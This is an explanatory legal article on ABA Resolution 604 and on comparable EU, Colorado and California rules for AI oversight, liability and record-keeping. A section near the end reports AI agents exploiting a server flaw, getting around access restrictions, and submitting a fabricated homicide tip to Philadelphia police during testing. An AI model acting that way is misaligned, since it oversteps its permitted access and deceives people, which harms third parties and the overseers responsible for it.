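# American Bar Association Resolution 604 (2023) on accountability and human oversight of artificial intelligence

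## How the American Bar Association drafted and adopted the resolution

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest voluntary association of lawyers in the United States, adopted Resolution 604 on 6 February 2023 at its midyear meeting in New Orleans. The resolution is a policy statement on who should control artificial intelligence (AI) systems and who should be accountable for the harm they cause. It is not a law or a rule of professional conduct, and it does not bind anyone.

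The American Bar Association's one-page *Resolution 604* (2023) sets out three guidelines. Those who develop, integrate, supply or operate AI systems should keep them under human authority, oversight and control. People and organizations should be accountable for the consequences of their use of AI, including injury that a court can remedy, unless they have taken reasonable measures against it. Developers should make their systems transparent and traceable by documenting key decisions about design and risk, while protecting intellectual property. The resolution also urges Congress, federal agencies, and state legislatures and regulators to follow these guidelines in legislation and standards. The sponsor explained its reasons in a paper filed with the resolution, which the ABA calls the report, but only the resolution is ABA policy.

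### How the ABA makes policy

The House of Delegates, the ABA's policy-making assembly, decided whether to adopt the resolution. It had 591 members at the time, according to Legal News' *ABA House of Delegates faces full agenda* (2023), and they came from the ABA's own bodies and from state, local and specialty bar associations. The House meets twice a year, and proposals become ABA policy only with its approval, according to the ABA's press release on the day of the vote, *ABA House adopts host of new policies* (2023).

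A proposal usually starts in one of the ABA's sections (groups of members who work in the same field of law), in a committee or task force, or in an outside bar association. The sponsor files a resolution with a report. Under the House's rules, the resolution must advance at least one of four goals: serving members, improving the profession, eliminating bias and enhancing diversity, or advancing the rule of law. The sponsors of Resolution 604 chose the rule of law.

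For the House meeting of 5 August 2024, the American Bar Association's *Important Dates* (2024) gave sponsors until 7 May to file and until 28 May to send in corrections. The House's Committee on Rules and Calendar met between those dates. The final list of co-sponsors was due on 10 June, eight weeks before the meeting and the same day as the printing deadline. The timetable for the New Orleans meeting seems to have been tighter, since the last co-sponsor of Resolution 604 voted less than seven weeks before the House met.

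In *2023 Midyear Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates*, the Delaware delegate Johnston (2023) told fellow lawyers that the practical effect of adopting a resolution is to authorize the ABA's officers, staff and volunteer leaders to advocate its position before legislators, courts and others.

At its next meeting, in August 2023, the ABA's House of Delegates approved three resolutions on cybersecurity. Resolution 608 urged Congress to make cybersecurity a legal duty for organizations, Resolution 609 concerned lawyers' own knowledge of new technologies, and Resolution 610 concerned law school courses. Lucy Thomson, the delegate who had introduced Resolution 604, said the three would supply "the policy needed for the ABA president to speak on cyber issues" and for the ABA to advocate in Congress, according to ABA Journal's *'Cybersecurity is a journey,' and lawyers' knowledge must be up to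 date* (2023). Laurel Bellows, a past president of the ABA, told the delegates that their support allowed the ABA to lobby Congress and the White House.

Parts of the ABA can speak without a vote of the House, but only for themselves. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, asked for views on technical standards for AI. *Comments of the American Bar Association Section of Science & Technology Law* (2019) carried a notice, printed twice, that neither the House nor the ABA's Board of Governors had approved the comments and that they should not be taken as the association's position. Such a notice weakens a lobbyist's position, which is a good part of the reason for taking a subject to the House.

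### The two earlier policies on AI

The House had voted on AI twice before. In August 2019 it approved Resolution 112, which the Science and Technology Law Section had proposed. According to LawSites' *ABA Votes to Urge Legal Profession to Address Emerging Legal and Ethical* (2019), the House urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues of using AI in legal practice, including biased, unexplained or opaque automated decisions, the ethical and beneficial use of AI, and oversight of AI and its vendors.

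Resolution 700 followed in February 2022 and concerned pretrial risk-assessment tools, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial and is safe to release. The House urged governments not to use such a tool unless the data behind it are transparent, public and validated to show no racial or other bias. It also asked for continuing independent evaluation. Stephen Saltzburg, who introduced the resolution for the Criminal Justice Section, argued that the assessments are "only as good as the data that goes into them". The vote was 322 to 30, according to ABA Journal's *Pretrial risk-assessment tools should only be used if they're transparent and unbiased* (2022).

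Both policies dealt with AI inside the legal system. They addressed the companies that make AI only indirectly, as vendors whom lawyers should supervise or as suppliers whose tools a county should not use without proof. In Resolution 604, the ABA directly addressed these companies and every other organization that deploys or uses AI, including those with no connection to the courts. The sponsors answered "No" on their form when asked whether anyone had submitted a similar resolution before.

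2Civility's *Professionalism Takeaways From the ABA Midyear Meeting* (2023), an article for lawyers on the New Orleans meeting, described the subject of Resolution 604 as guidelines for using AI in the legal profession, which fits Resolution 112 much better. The drafters stated in a footnote to their report that Resolution 604 does not purport to alter lawyers' obligations under the rules of professional conduct.

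The new policy addressed a wider audience than the two earlier resolutions but covered a narrower range of subjects. Bias, which was central to both earlier resolutions, does not appear in the three guidelines. The report discusses biased systems at some length as a reason for accountability, but another footnote lists algorithmic bias, along with privacy, intellectual property infringement and access to justice, among issues that "may be appropriate for future ABA resolutions".

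### A year of drafting

Thomson told the House that a group of AI experts from across the association had spent the past year developing the resolution, according to ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023). Most other public information about the drafting comes from the General Information Form, a questionnaire that the sponsor completes and attaches to the report.

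The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, which describes itself as a clearinghouse for the association's cybersecurity activities, policy proposals and advocacy, formally sponsored the resolution. Its co-chairs, Claudia Rast and Maureen Kelly, signed the report. Rast was at the law firm Butzel Long and Kelly at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, according to *ABA Adopts Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a short account from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organization.

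The form lists Thomson and Roland Trope, a lawyer in New York, as contacts for delegates' questions before the meeting. Thomson, who practised in Washington and sat in the House for the District of Columbia Bar, was a founding member of the task force and a past chair of the Science and Technology Law Section. ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips* credits Thomson with developing the resolution together with the wider group of experts. The form does not name an author, but it seems reasonable to infer that Trope helped write the resolution, because he later became a vice chair of the ABA's separate task force on AI, which Thomson chaired.

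Four other ABA bodies co-sponsored the resolution. The Tort, Trial and Insurance Practice Section voted to do so on 16 November 2022, and the Standing Committee on Law and National Security on 19 November. The task force, which was the sponsor, and the Antitrust Law Section both voted on 2 December, and the Science and Technology Law Section voted on 20 December. Because two co-sponsors voted before the task force did, a draft must have been circulating by mid-November.

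In a 2019 letter to NIST, the Science and Technology Law Section asked the government to rely on voluntary standards and wrote that the lead in technology and innovation "must come from industry". It later backed Resolution 604, which asks Congress and the states for legislation. The two positions are compatible, because the letter dealt with technical standards and the resolution deals mainly with responsibility, but the Section's emphasis had changed.

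The form also lists the bodies to which the sponsors referred the proposal, including eleven sections (among them Business Law, Criminal Justice, Intellectual Property and Litigation), the divisions for young lawyers, senior lawyers and law practice, and the committee on professional responsibility. The executive summary that follows the form lists "None" under minority views. The sponsors therefore had no dissent to report when they wrote the summary, but the entry doesn't show how the delegates later voted.

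### The AI that the drafters had in mind

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after two of the five bodies had voted. *Year 1 Report on the Impact of AI* (2024), by the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, traces the legal profession's interest in generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content) to that release. Resolution 604 was nearly finished by then, and its accompanying report describes an earlier stage of the technology.

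The report's overview of recent innovations begins with customer-service chatbots and self-driving cars. The drafters expected self-driving cars confined to mapped areas to reach the market within five to ten years. The overview also covers Watson, the IBM system that beat the human champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*; AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go; Deep Patient, a diagnostic assistant for hospital doctors; and weapons that can pick out targets without human intervention. Its only examples of generative AI are a work of art that sold for over $400,000 and deepfakes, fabricated videos that viewers can hardly tell from real ones.

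The drafters' examples for accountability are mostly systems that sort people, such as software that evaluates job applicants, decides who gets a loan, screens tenants, or predicts for a bail hearing whether a defendant will reoffend. They describe how Amazon abandoned a résumé-reviewing program after it turned out to discriminate against women, because it had learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. They also cite research on commercial facial-analysis programs, which had an error rate of 0.8 percent for light-skinned men and 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women. The guidelines are well suited to nearly all of these cases, in which an organization uses a system to make a decision about someone who may never learn the reason.

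The report mentions ChatGPT once, in the footnote about lawyers' professional duties. The drafters warn there that a lawyer who uses it may put client confidences at risk, because human reviewers read some of the conversations. They cite an article dated 31 January 2023, so someone was still editing the report within a week of the vote. The drafters added the warning without revising the examples. The resolution does not exclude chatbots, though, because it covers "AI systems and capabilities" without defining them.

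### The debate and the vote

Thomson opened the debate on 6 February by telling the delegates that it was not appropriate to shift legal responsibility from responsible people and legal entities "to a computer or to an algorithm". The report makes the same argument throughout. Records of how developers designed and built a system would help courts resolve disputes about it.

Bellows spoke in favor, calling the resolution a prime example of why the House matters to every citizen. She also said that keeping up with AI was part of a lawyer's responsibility. Al Harvey, a delegate from the Senior Lawyers Division, brought up ChatGPT. The Federalist Society reported that Harvey described law professors' trouble with students using it and mentioned legal services organizations that wanted AI to do work for clients. Lawmakers were about to write rules, and Harvey wanted the ABA to have "a seat at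 the table". Harvey was arguing more for having a policy on AI than for these particular guidelines. The published accounts of the debate mention no speech against the resolution.

They give no vote count either. The American Bar Association's *House of Delegates Resolutions* (2023), the official list of results, gives the result only as "Adopted". The resolution drew little notice at a meeting where delegates argued at length over law school admission tests and an ethics code for the Supreme Court. The ABA left it out of that day's press release, and *ABA Midyear Report* (Shirts, 2023), by an Idaho delegate, does not mention it among the main debates.

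The official list contains wording from an earlier draft. In its one-sentence summary, the ABA urges "the Courts" as well as legislatures and agencies to follow the guidelines in "legal decisions" as well as in legislation and standards. Neither phrase is in the adopted text. The report also retains earlier wording, quoting the second guideline with "enterprises" where the House adopted "organizations". Four other resolutions on the list are labeled "Adopted as Revised" and this one is not, which suggests that the sponsors removed the reference to courts before the debate began. The original filing does not appear to be publicly available, so the reason for the change is unknown.

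## Human control and responsibility for harm

The guidelines on human control and on accountability are each a single sentence, and the drafters left most of the important words undefined.

### Who has to keep AI under human control

The guideline on control applies to developers, integrators, suppliers and operators of AI systems, all of whom the American Bar Association calls "Developers". A hospital that operates a diagnostic program it bought is therefore a Developer, and so is a consultant who connects the program to the hospital's records. The resolution does not define "operator". Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is probably only a user, but the text would support either reading.

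Resolution 604 calls on developers to ensure that their systems are "subject to human authority, oversight, and control". The report does not distinguish between these three terms. A natural reading is that authority is the right to decide, oversight is watching what the system does, and control is the ability to change or stop it. A bank could have a loan officer approve every decision, have the officer watch for errors and step in, or have a manager set the lending rules and leave the rest to software. Any of these might satisfy the guideline, although they give loan applicants very different protection.

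The report's examples do little to narrow the meaning of human control. The report quotes Google's promise of "appropriate human direction and control" and an Australian principle that human oversight "should be enabled". It also describes, without comment, a program at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to build "trusted algorithmic decision-makers" for military operations. The most practical hint is in its list of decisions that developers should record, which includes human control over a system's inputs and outputs.

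The appendix lists a congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed twice after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft, but that authority did little to help them. The guideline doesn't require the person in charge to understand the system.

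### What an overseer must be able to do in EU and Colorado law

The European Union's AI Act specifies what people must be able to do when they oversee a system it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

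The company that provides the system must build in measures for human oversight or tell the customer which ones to take. These measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the customer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

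No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some in employment, education and law enforcement. An amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission's text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

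The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a shorter test. People who receive an adverse decision on a job, a loan, housing or a similar matter can ask for "meaningful human review" if AI materially influenced the decision. The organization must provide the review as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

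A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every rejection an AI system recommends would fail the Colorado test but might satisfy the ABA's guideline, because the system is still subject to human control even if the recruiter never exercises it.

### Who is accountable, and for what

The guideline on accountability refers to "responsible individuals and organizations" rather than "Developers", and does not explain what makes someone responsible. The drafters partly answer this when they argue against shifting responsibility to an algorithm. A court can hold to account only those with the legal status to be sued, such as human beings and corporations. Robots and algorithms are property and cannot be sued, so an injured person would have nobody to sue if no person or company were responsible. This is a good argument against blaming the machine, but it does not help to decide who is responsible among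 the people who made, sold and used it.

Under the resolution, organizations should be accountable for the "consequences" of their use of AI, including any "legally cognizable" injury, meaning harm of a kind that a court can remedy. An unlawful job rejection is such an injury, but the annoyance of dealing with a useless chatbot usually isn't. The word "including" suggests that organizations should also be accountable for some consequences that no court would remedy, perhaps to a regulator or the public, but the resolution does not specify to whom or how.

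In the report, the drafters quote a version of this guideline that differs from the adopted text in more than the word "enterprises". It refers to harm caused by "their use", while the House adopted "their actions or use". The adopted wording is wider in both respects. A government agency is an organization but not obviously an enterprise. A company that trains and sells a model may never use it on anyone, but training and selling are actions. *American Bar Association Adopts New AI Accountability Resolution* (2023), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the policy as covering those who "develop, deploy, and use" AI. The adopted text supports that description better than the quoted version does.

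### The exception for reasonable measures

Under Resolution 604, people and organizations are not accountable if they have "taken reasonable measures to mitigate against that harm or injury". The accompanying report repeats this exception but does not explain it, so what it excuses can only be inferred from the wording.

Read literally, the exception resembles the law of negligence, which makes someone liable for failing to take reasonable care. But it may be more favorable to the injured person, who normally has to prove carelessness in a negligence case. The word "unless" suggests that the organization would instead have to prove that it was careful, presumably with the records recommended in the third guideline.

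Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries however much care it took. The conflict with the resolution's exception for those who took care is limited, because many American courts judge a product's design partly by whether a reasonable alternative existed, and courts have disagreed on whether software is a product.

The exception conflicts more sharply with discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring practices with a disparate impact, which disproportionately exclude a group such as women, whether or not anyone intended it. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and careful testing of the software is not enough by itself. On a literal reading of the exception, careful testing might well be enough, which is odd because biased hiring software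 is one of the drafters' own reasons for wanting accountability.

The words "legally cognizable" could reasonably be read to leave these questions to existing law. A court would then decide whether an injury has a remedy, and on what terms, as it would have without the resolution. "Reasonable measures" would mean whatever the relevant law accepts as an excuse. In a discrimination case this might be proof that the screening is necessary for the job, while in some strict liability cases the law would accept almost no excuse. The report gives this reading some support, since it states that existing laws can be used against discrimination by AI and presents accountability as a way to make organizations comply with those laws.

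The reply fits the drafters' purpose better than it fits their wording. The exception applies to "that harm or injury", meaning the legally cognizable harm just mentioned, so it is redundant if existing law already determines what excuses such harm.

This matters little in a lawsuit today because an ABA policy is not a defense. But if a state followed the ABA's request and copied the sentence into a statute without a clause preserving other laws, careful companies would gain a new argument against strict liability and disparate-impact claims.

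### A résumé-screening tool with three organizations behind it

Suppose a supplier licenses a general language model to a software vendor. The vendor adapts it to score résumés, using an employer's records of past hires, most of whom were men. The employer rejects everyone below a certain score, and the tool wrongly turns away qualified women, much as Amazon's did.

| | Guideline on control | Guideline on accountability | Measures that might excuse it |
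|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Applies: it develops and supplies the model | Probably applies, through its "actions" in training and selling the model | Testing the model for sex bias; warning customers about its use in hiring |
| Software vendor | Applies: it integrates the model and supplies the tool | Applies, through building and selling the tool | Comparing scores for matched résumés of men and women; correcting the training records; telling the employer about known flaws |
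| Employer | Applies: it operates the tool | Applies, through its use of the tool | Checking rejection rates by sex; having trained staff read rejected résumés; suspending the tool if a gap appears |

The supplier could also invoke the "supplier/component part doctrine", which a footnote states "would apply" in developing rules of liability. Under this doctrine, the maker of a component that is not defective is not liable for a defect in a larger product that another company built with it. The supplier could argue that its model was sound until the vendor trained it on lopsided records. If the model already favored men's résumés when it left the supplier, the doctrine would probably not help.

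The drafters do not explain what counts as a defect in a model that can do thousands of things. They also do not mention that, under a common limit on the doctrine, a component maker can be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the design of the finished product. A supplier whose engineers helped build the résumé tool would have a weaker defense than one that only sold access to its model.

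The guideline is harder to apply when everyone was careful. Suppose the supplier tested its model, the vendor tested the tool, and the employer hired an auditor, but the tool still rejected qualified women for a reason that nobody found. Read literally, the guideline makes none of these parties accountable, and the women bear the loss. This result is awkward because the drafters wanted an injured person to have somebody to sue. The women could still bring a Title VII claim against the employer, which would have to justify its screening.

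The guideline offers no way to divide responsibility among the three if only some of them were careful. For example, the employer might say it relied on the vendor's tests, while the vendor might say the employer set the passing score too high.

### How newer laws treat the same problem

Under Colorado's new law, a court hearing a suit under the state's anti-discrimination laws must allocate responsibility between the "developer" of an AI system and its "deployer" (the organization that uses it) according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and the system materially influenced the decision. Developers and deployers generally cannot use a contract to pass on liability for their own discriminatory conduct. Neither using AI nor complying with the new law is a defense.

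The Colorado General Assembly also treats component makers differently than the ABA's footnote does. A component maker counts as a developer if it designed or marketed its component for use in such decisions, but not if another company built the component into the system without the maker's actual knowledge. In the résumé example, the supplier's position would therefore depend on what it sold the model for and what it knew, whereas under the footnote it would depend on whether the model was defective.

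The law replaces the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which will never take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The 2024 Act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, a standard close to the ABA's "reasonable measures". *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the new law eliminates the duty to prevent such discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the new requirements on notices, records and review. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it preserves their existing rights.

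The statute that replaced the Colorado AI Act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. As of May 2026, a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

California has enacted a rule close to the drafters' point about algorithms. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those three verbs describe almost exactly what the supplier, the vendor and the employer did in the résumé example. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

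The California law stops defendants from blaming the software but leaves their other defenses in place. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law has no exception for reasonable measures and does not need one, because it creates no new liability. California already makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care", so a company can still defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it was careful. This approach seems safer than the ABA's wording because it removes one defense without changing strict liability or discrimination law.

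The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) imposes stricter liability than the resolution but covers fewer kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. Reasonable care is not a general defense, although a manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination by itself, so the rejected women would have to rely on other laws. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

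Lawmakers had plenty of reasons besides Resolution 604 to take up the same questions, so the similarities between these laws and the resolution are not evidence that it influenced them.

### When an AI agent acts on its own

In the résumé example, an organization chooses to use AI for a particular decision. AI agents, which carry out tasks through actions such as browsing websites and filling in forms, can cause harm that nobody chose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases involving the company's model Claude. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved federal, state and local agency websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

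On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. The tip was flagged as spam and never went to investigators. Anthropic notified the police more than eleven weeks later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

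Under the guidelines, Anthropic is responsible for this because it built the model and ran the test, making it both developer and operator. It could not shift that responsibility to Claude.

It is less clear whether Claude was under human control. Anthropic wrote the instructions and could have stopped the test, so it had authority and, in principle, control. Its oversight was weaker, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". An agent can submit a form in seconds, so the ability to intervene is of little use unless a person or monitoring software is watching at that moment. The guideline does not specify how closely anyone should watch.

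The guideline on accountability is also hard to apply. The police did not act on the tip, so they have no obvious injury for which a court would grant a remedy. Anthropic might still be accountable for other "consequences", such as the time the police spent on the matter, but the resolution does not specify what that accountability would involve.

The wording also fits agents imperfectly. The House adopted "their actions or use of AI systems", while elsewhere in the report the drafters refer to harm from the actions of "the AI systems or capabilities" themselves. Filling in a form was arguably part of Anthropic's use of Claude. Exploiting a flaw in an outside server is harder to describe that way, unless setting an agent to work counts as using it for everything it then does. The drafters' broader wording would cover both.

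The guideline makes an exception for those who took reasonable measures. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. These were real precautions, but Anthropic probably should have expected an agent visiting random live webpages to find forms. It later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. The guideline does not say whether measures taken after the event count. The police asked for more than reasonable measures, saying that AI companies must "take all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*.

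If a customer had been running the agent, the customer and Anthropic could each have blamed the other, as in the résumé example. Under California's law, neither could argue that Claude had acted autonomously, but both could argue that they had not foreseen what it would do. That argument would be harder for Anthropic now that it has published a list of such actions.

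## Transparency and traceability through records

Under the third guideline in the American Bar Association's resolution, developers should ensure transparency and traceability "by documenting key decisions" about the design and risk of the data sets, procedures and outcomes behind their systems, while protecting intellectual property. Judging whether a company took reasonable measures against harm requires evidence of what it did, which these records can provide. Both the company that writes a credit-scoring program and the bank that buys and operates it have records to keep.

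### Disclosure to the public and records for investigators

In the report, transparency means disclosure to the people a system affects. The drafters took this idea from the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it harms should get plain information about the factors and logic behind the result so they can challenge it. The drafters mention people who lose a job, a loan or a place on a flight and often learn only that a computer processed the decision.

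The quoted OECD passage also limits disclosure, which should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction. It does not generally extend to source code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and which few people could use. A rejected borrower should therefore learn which factors affected the decision but need not see the code.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how developers built a system and why it produced a result. The ABA's definition follows one of the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. Under it, "relevant personnel" should understand the technology and how it was developed, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The phrase most naturally refers to the organization's own engineers, managers and auditors. The definition makes no provision for the people affected by the system, which is understandable given its military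 origin.

The guideline relies on documentation for both transparency and traceability. This works well enough for traceability, which consists largely of good records, but less well for transparency, because outsiders can't see a company's records until someone shares them.

### What to write down, and when

The report lists examples of decisions to document at each stage of a system's life. The table pairs them with entries a bank might make for a model that scores home loan applications. The bank and its figures are invented.

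| Stage | The drafters' examples | The bank's entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Expected uses; when people rely on AI in a decision; human control over inputs and outputs | The model scores every application; a loan officer can override it |
| Data | Types, quantities and sources of training data | 80,000 past loans; job histories now come from a new supplier |
| AI risk assessment | Unintended bias; hazardous use | Sex bias rated a low risk because the model does not see applicants' sex |
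| Cybersecurity | Unauthorized access to the data or model; tampering | Four employees can change the training data |
| Design and development | Trade-offs; review of code and model | The new supplier covers more applicants but measures time in a job differently |
| Testing | Malfunctions, unintended outputs, corrections | 3 March: fewer errors overall; fewer approvals for women |
| Deployment | None | 10 March: new version goes live; passing score rises from 640 to 650 |

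The heading "Deployment" has no text under it. This gap is unfortunate because many faults appear only once a system is used with real customers. A footnote partly fills it by defining the "outcomes" to document as including both the decisions people make based on a system's results and the decisions the system would produce for other groups of users. Under that definition, the bank should compare its results for men and women.

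Resolution 604 recommends "contemporaneous records", made with automated tools where these exist. It argues for this only briefly, but the reasons are familiar from ordinary litigation. People who explain a decision after it has gone wrong know how it turned out and have an interest in the answer, whereas a note dated 3 March is evidence of what testers knew that day. Records also preserve facts that would otherwise be lost. If a bank overwrites an old model and its data, no one can rebuild them from memory.

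### Tracing a fall in loan approvals

The main practical use the report identifies for such records is root cause analysis, in which investigators trace a failure to its cause and then try to prevent a recurrence. Suppose the bank's approval rate for women falls from 61 to 48 percent after 10 March, while the rate for men barely changes.

An investigator first checks whether the applicants have changed by running the archived old version, with its old settings and data, on the last 1,000 women who applied. The old version would have approved 610 of them, while the new version approved 480, so the cause of the difference lies in the system.

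The records list three changes: more recent loans in the training data, a new supplier of job histories, and a higher passing score. The investigator rebuilds the new version three times, reversing one change each time. The new version still approves 480 women with the older loans. It approves 490 with the old passing score and 600 with the old supplier. The change of supplier therefore accounts for 120 of the 130 lost approvals.

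According to the design note, the old supplier counted the months since an employer hired someone, while the new one counts the months since the last break in pay. So a woman who has held her job for ten years but took unpaid maternity leave last year looks like a new employee. The bank can restore the old measure, reconsider the rejected applications, and compare results by sex before each release.

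If the women sued and the bank had kept only its loan files, a court could see that approvals had fallen, but not whether the model or the applicants had changed. An expert might show that the current model penalizes gaps in employment, but the court would still not know who chose that measure, what alternatives the bank had considered, or whether anyone had noticed the effect. The testing note shows that the bank's own staff recorded the drop a week before the bank released the new version, which counts against the bank.

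Records that could prove a company's care could equally prove its carelessness, so a cautious company might prefer to write less down. The report accompanying Resolution 604 states that the resolution "will ensure" that courts can resolve disputes about AI by specifying the essential information. That claim is too strong, because the list of information appears only in the report and nobody has a duty to follow it.

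### Who gets to see the records

The guideline does not specify who may read the documents. The bank could keep every record in the table, show them to no one outside the bank, and send each rejected applicant a one-line refusal, and it would arguably have complied. The report's definition of transparency supports the opposite reading, but the guideline does not include that definition. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately entitles borrowers to a statement of the reasons for a refusal, but job applicants have no general federal right of that kind.

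The proviso on intellectual property makes it easier for developers to withhold information. The adopted text makes protecting intellectual property a condition on transparency and traceability, while the ABA Journal's paraphrase treats it as a second purpose of documenting key decisions. The House did not say how much a developer may withhold or who decides, which in practice leaves the first decision to the developer. The OECD's exception for code and datasets is narrower because it keeps the duty to give people meaningful information.

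A defender of the guideline could reply that it does not need to say who will read the records, because courts and regulators can already compel disclosure. Plaintiffs can demand relevant documents, and state attorneys general can issue subpoenas, as a coalition of states did to OpenAI on 12 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). The guideline would ensure that there are records to disclose, which is a fair answer for a policy that lawyers wrote with courts in mind.

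But it helps only people who already suspect something. A woman with a single refusal letter cannot see a fall of 13 percentage points. If she sues, the bank can ask the judge to restrict trade secrets to the lawyers and their experts, so she and the public may never see the key documents. Hiring an expert to rebuild the model might cost more than she could recover. The records may also be gone, because the guideline sets no period for keeping them. American companies generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but until then the bank could routinely delete its old versions unless another law required it to keep them.

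An independent auditor could examine the records before anyone sues. With AB 1405 and SB 813, California joined Connecticut and Virginia to become the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### Whether records can explain a large neural network

The bank's investigator could rebuild a small scoring model several times and compare the results, but few people could afford to do that with the model behind a chatbot. The drafters wrote optimistically that traceability would let companies "better understand the entire reasoning process".

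Recent research gives little support for this for large language models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 95 publications on the subject. A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these do not link back to the training data by default. One public dataset of web text contains up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even a perfect record of where that text came from would not show which parts of it led to a particular answer.

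Developers can build some tracing into a model if they plan for it. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five training datasets a tag and trained two models to add the right tag to an answer whenever the developer put a special marker in the prompt. The models identified the correct dataset about 96 percent of the time. A method that only compared wording was correct 94 percent of the time, so the datasets were probably easy to tell apart. But when the researchers limited answers to a single letter, methods applied from outside the model stopped working, while the tags remained accurate.

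This is useful for root cause analysis, because a developer who knows which dataset is at fault can remove it. But the tag is far from an explanation, because it is itself a prediction by the model and identifies a source without giving a reason. The two models had 8 billion parameters each, while Hohensinner and colleagues mention one with a trillion.

An accurate description of training data can leave out information that an investigator needs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. An investigator trying to explain that preference would get no help from a record that described the data only as "number sequences", but could start from one that named the model that produced them and its instructions. *Subliminal Learning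 is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) re-examines these experiments and attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, which is a reason to record the training method as well.

The drafters' list covers data sources and the main design choices, so it would capture much of this. Such records can explain how a large model came to be the way it is, but usually not why it gave a particular person a particular answer.

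### Legal duties to document in the EU and California

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must include, such as "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". This is close to the ABA's "key decisions", but usefully adds the reasons for them. Companies must also record where their data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, how they looked for bias, and how much computing power and energy they used. For models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones with a large effect on the EU market, they must add their evaluation results and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

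The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53* specifies who receives information about a model. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the full documentation. Providers must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

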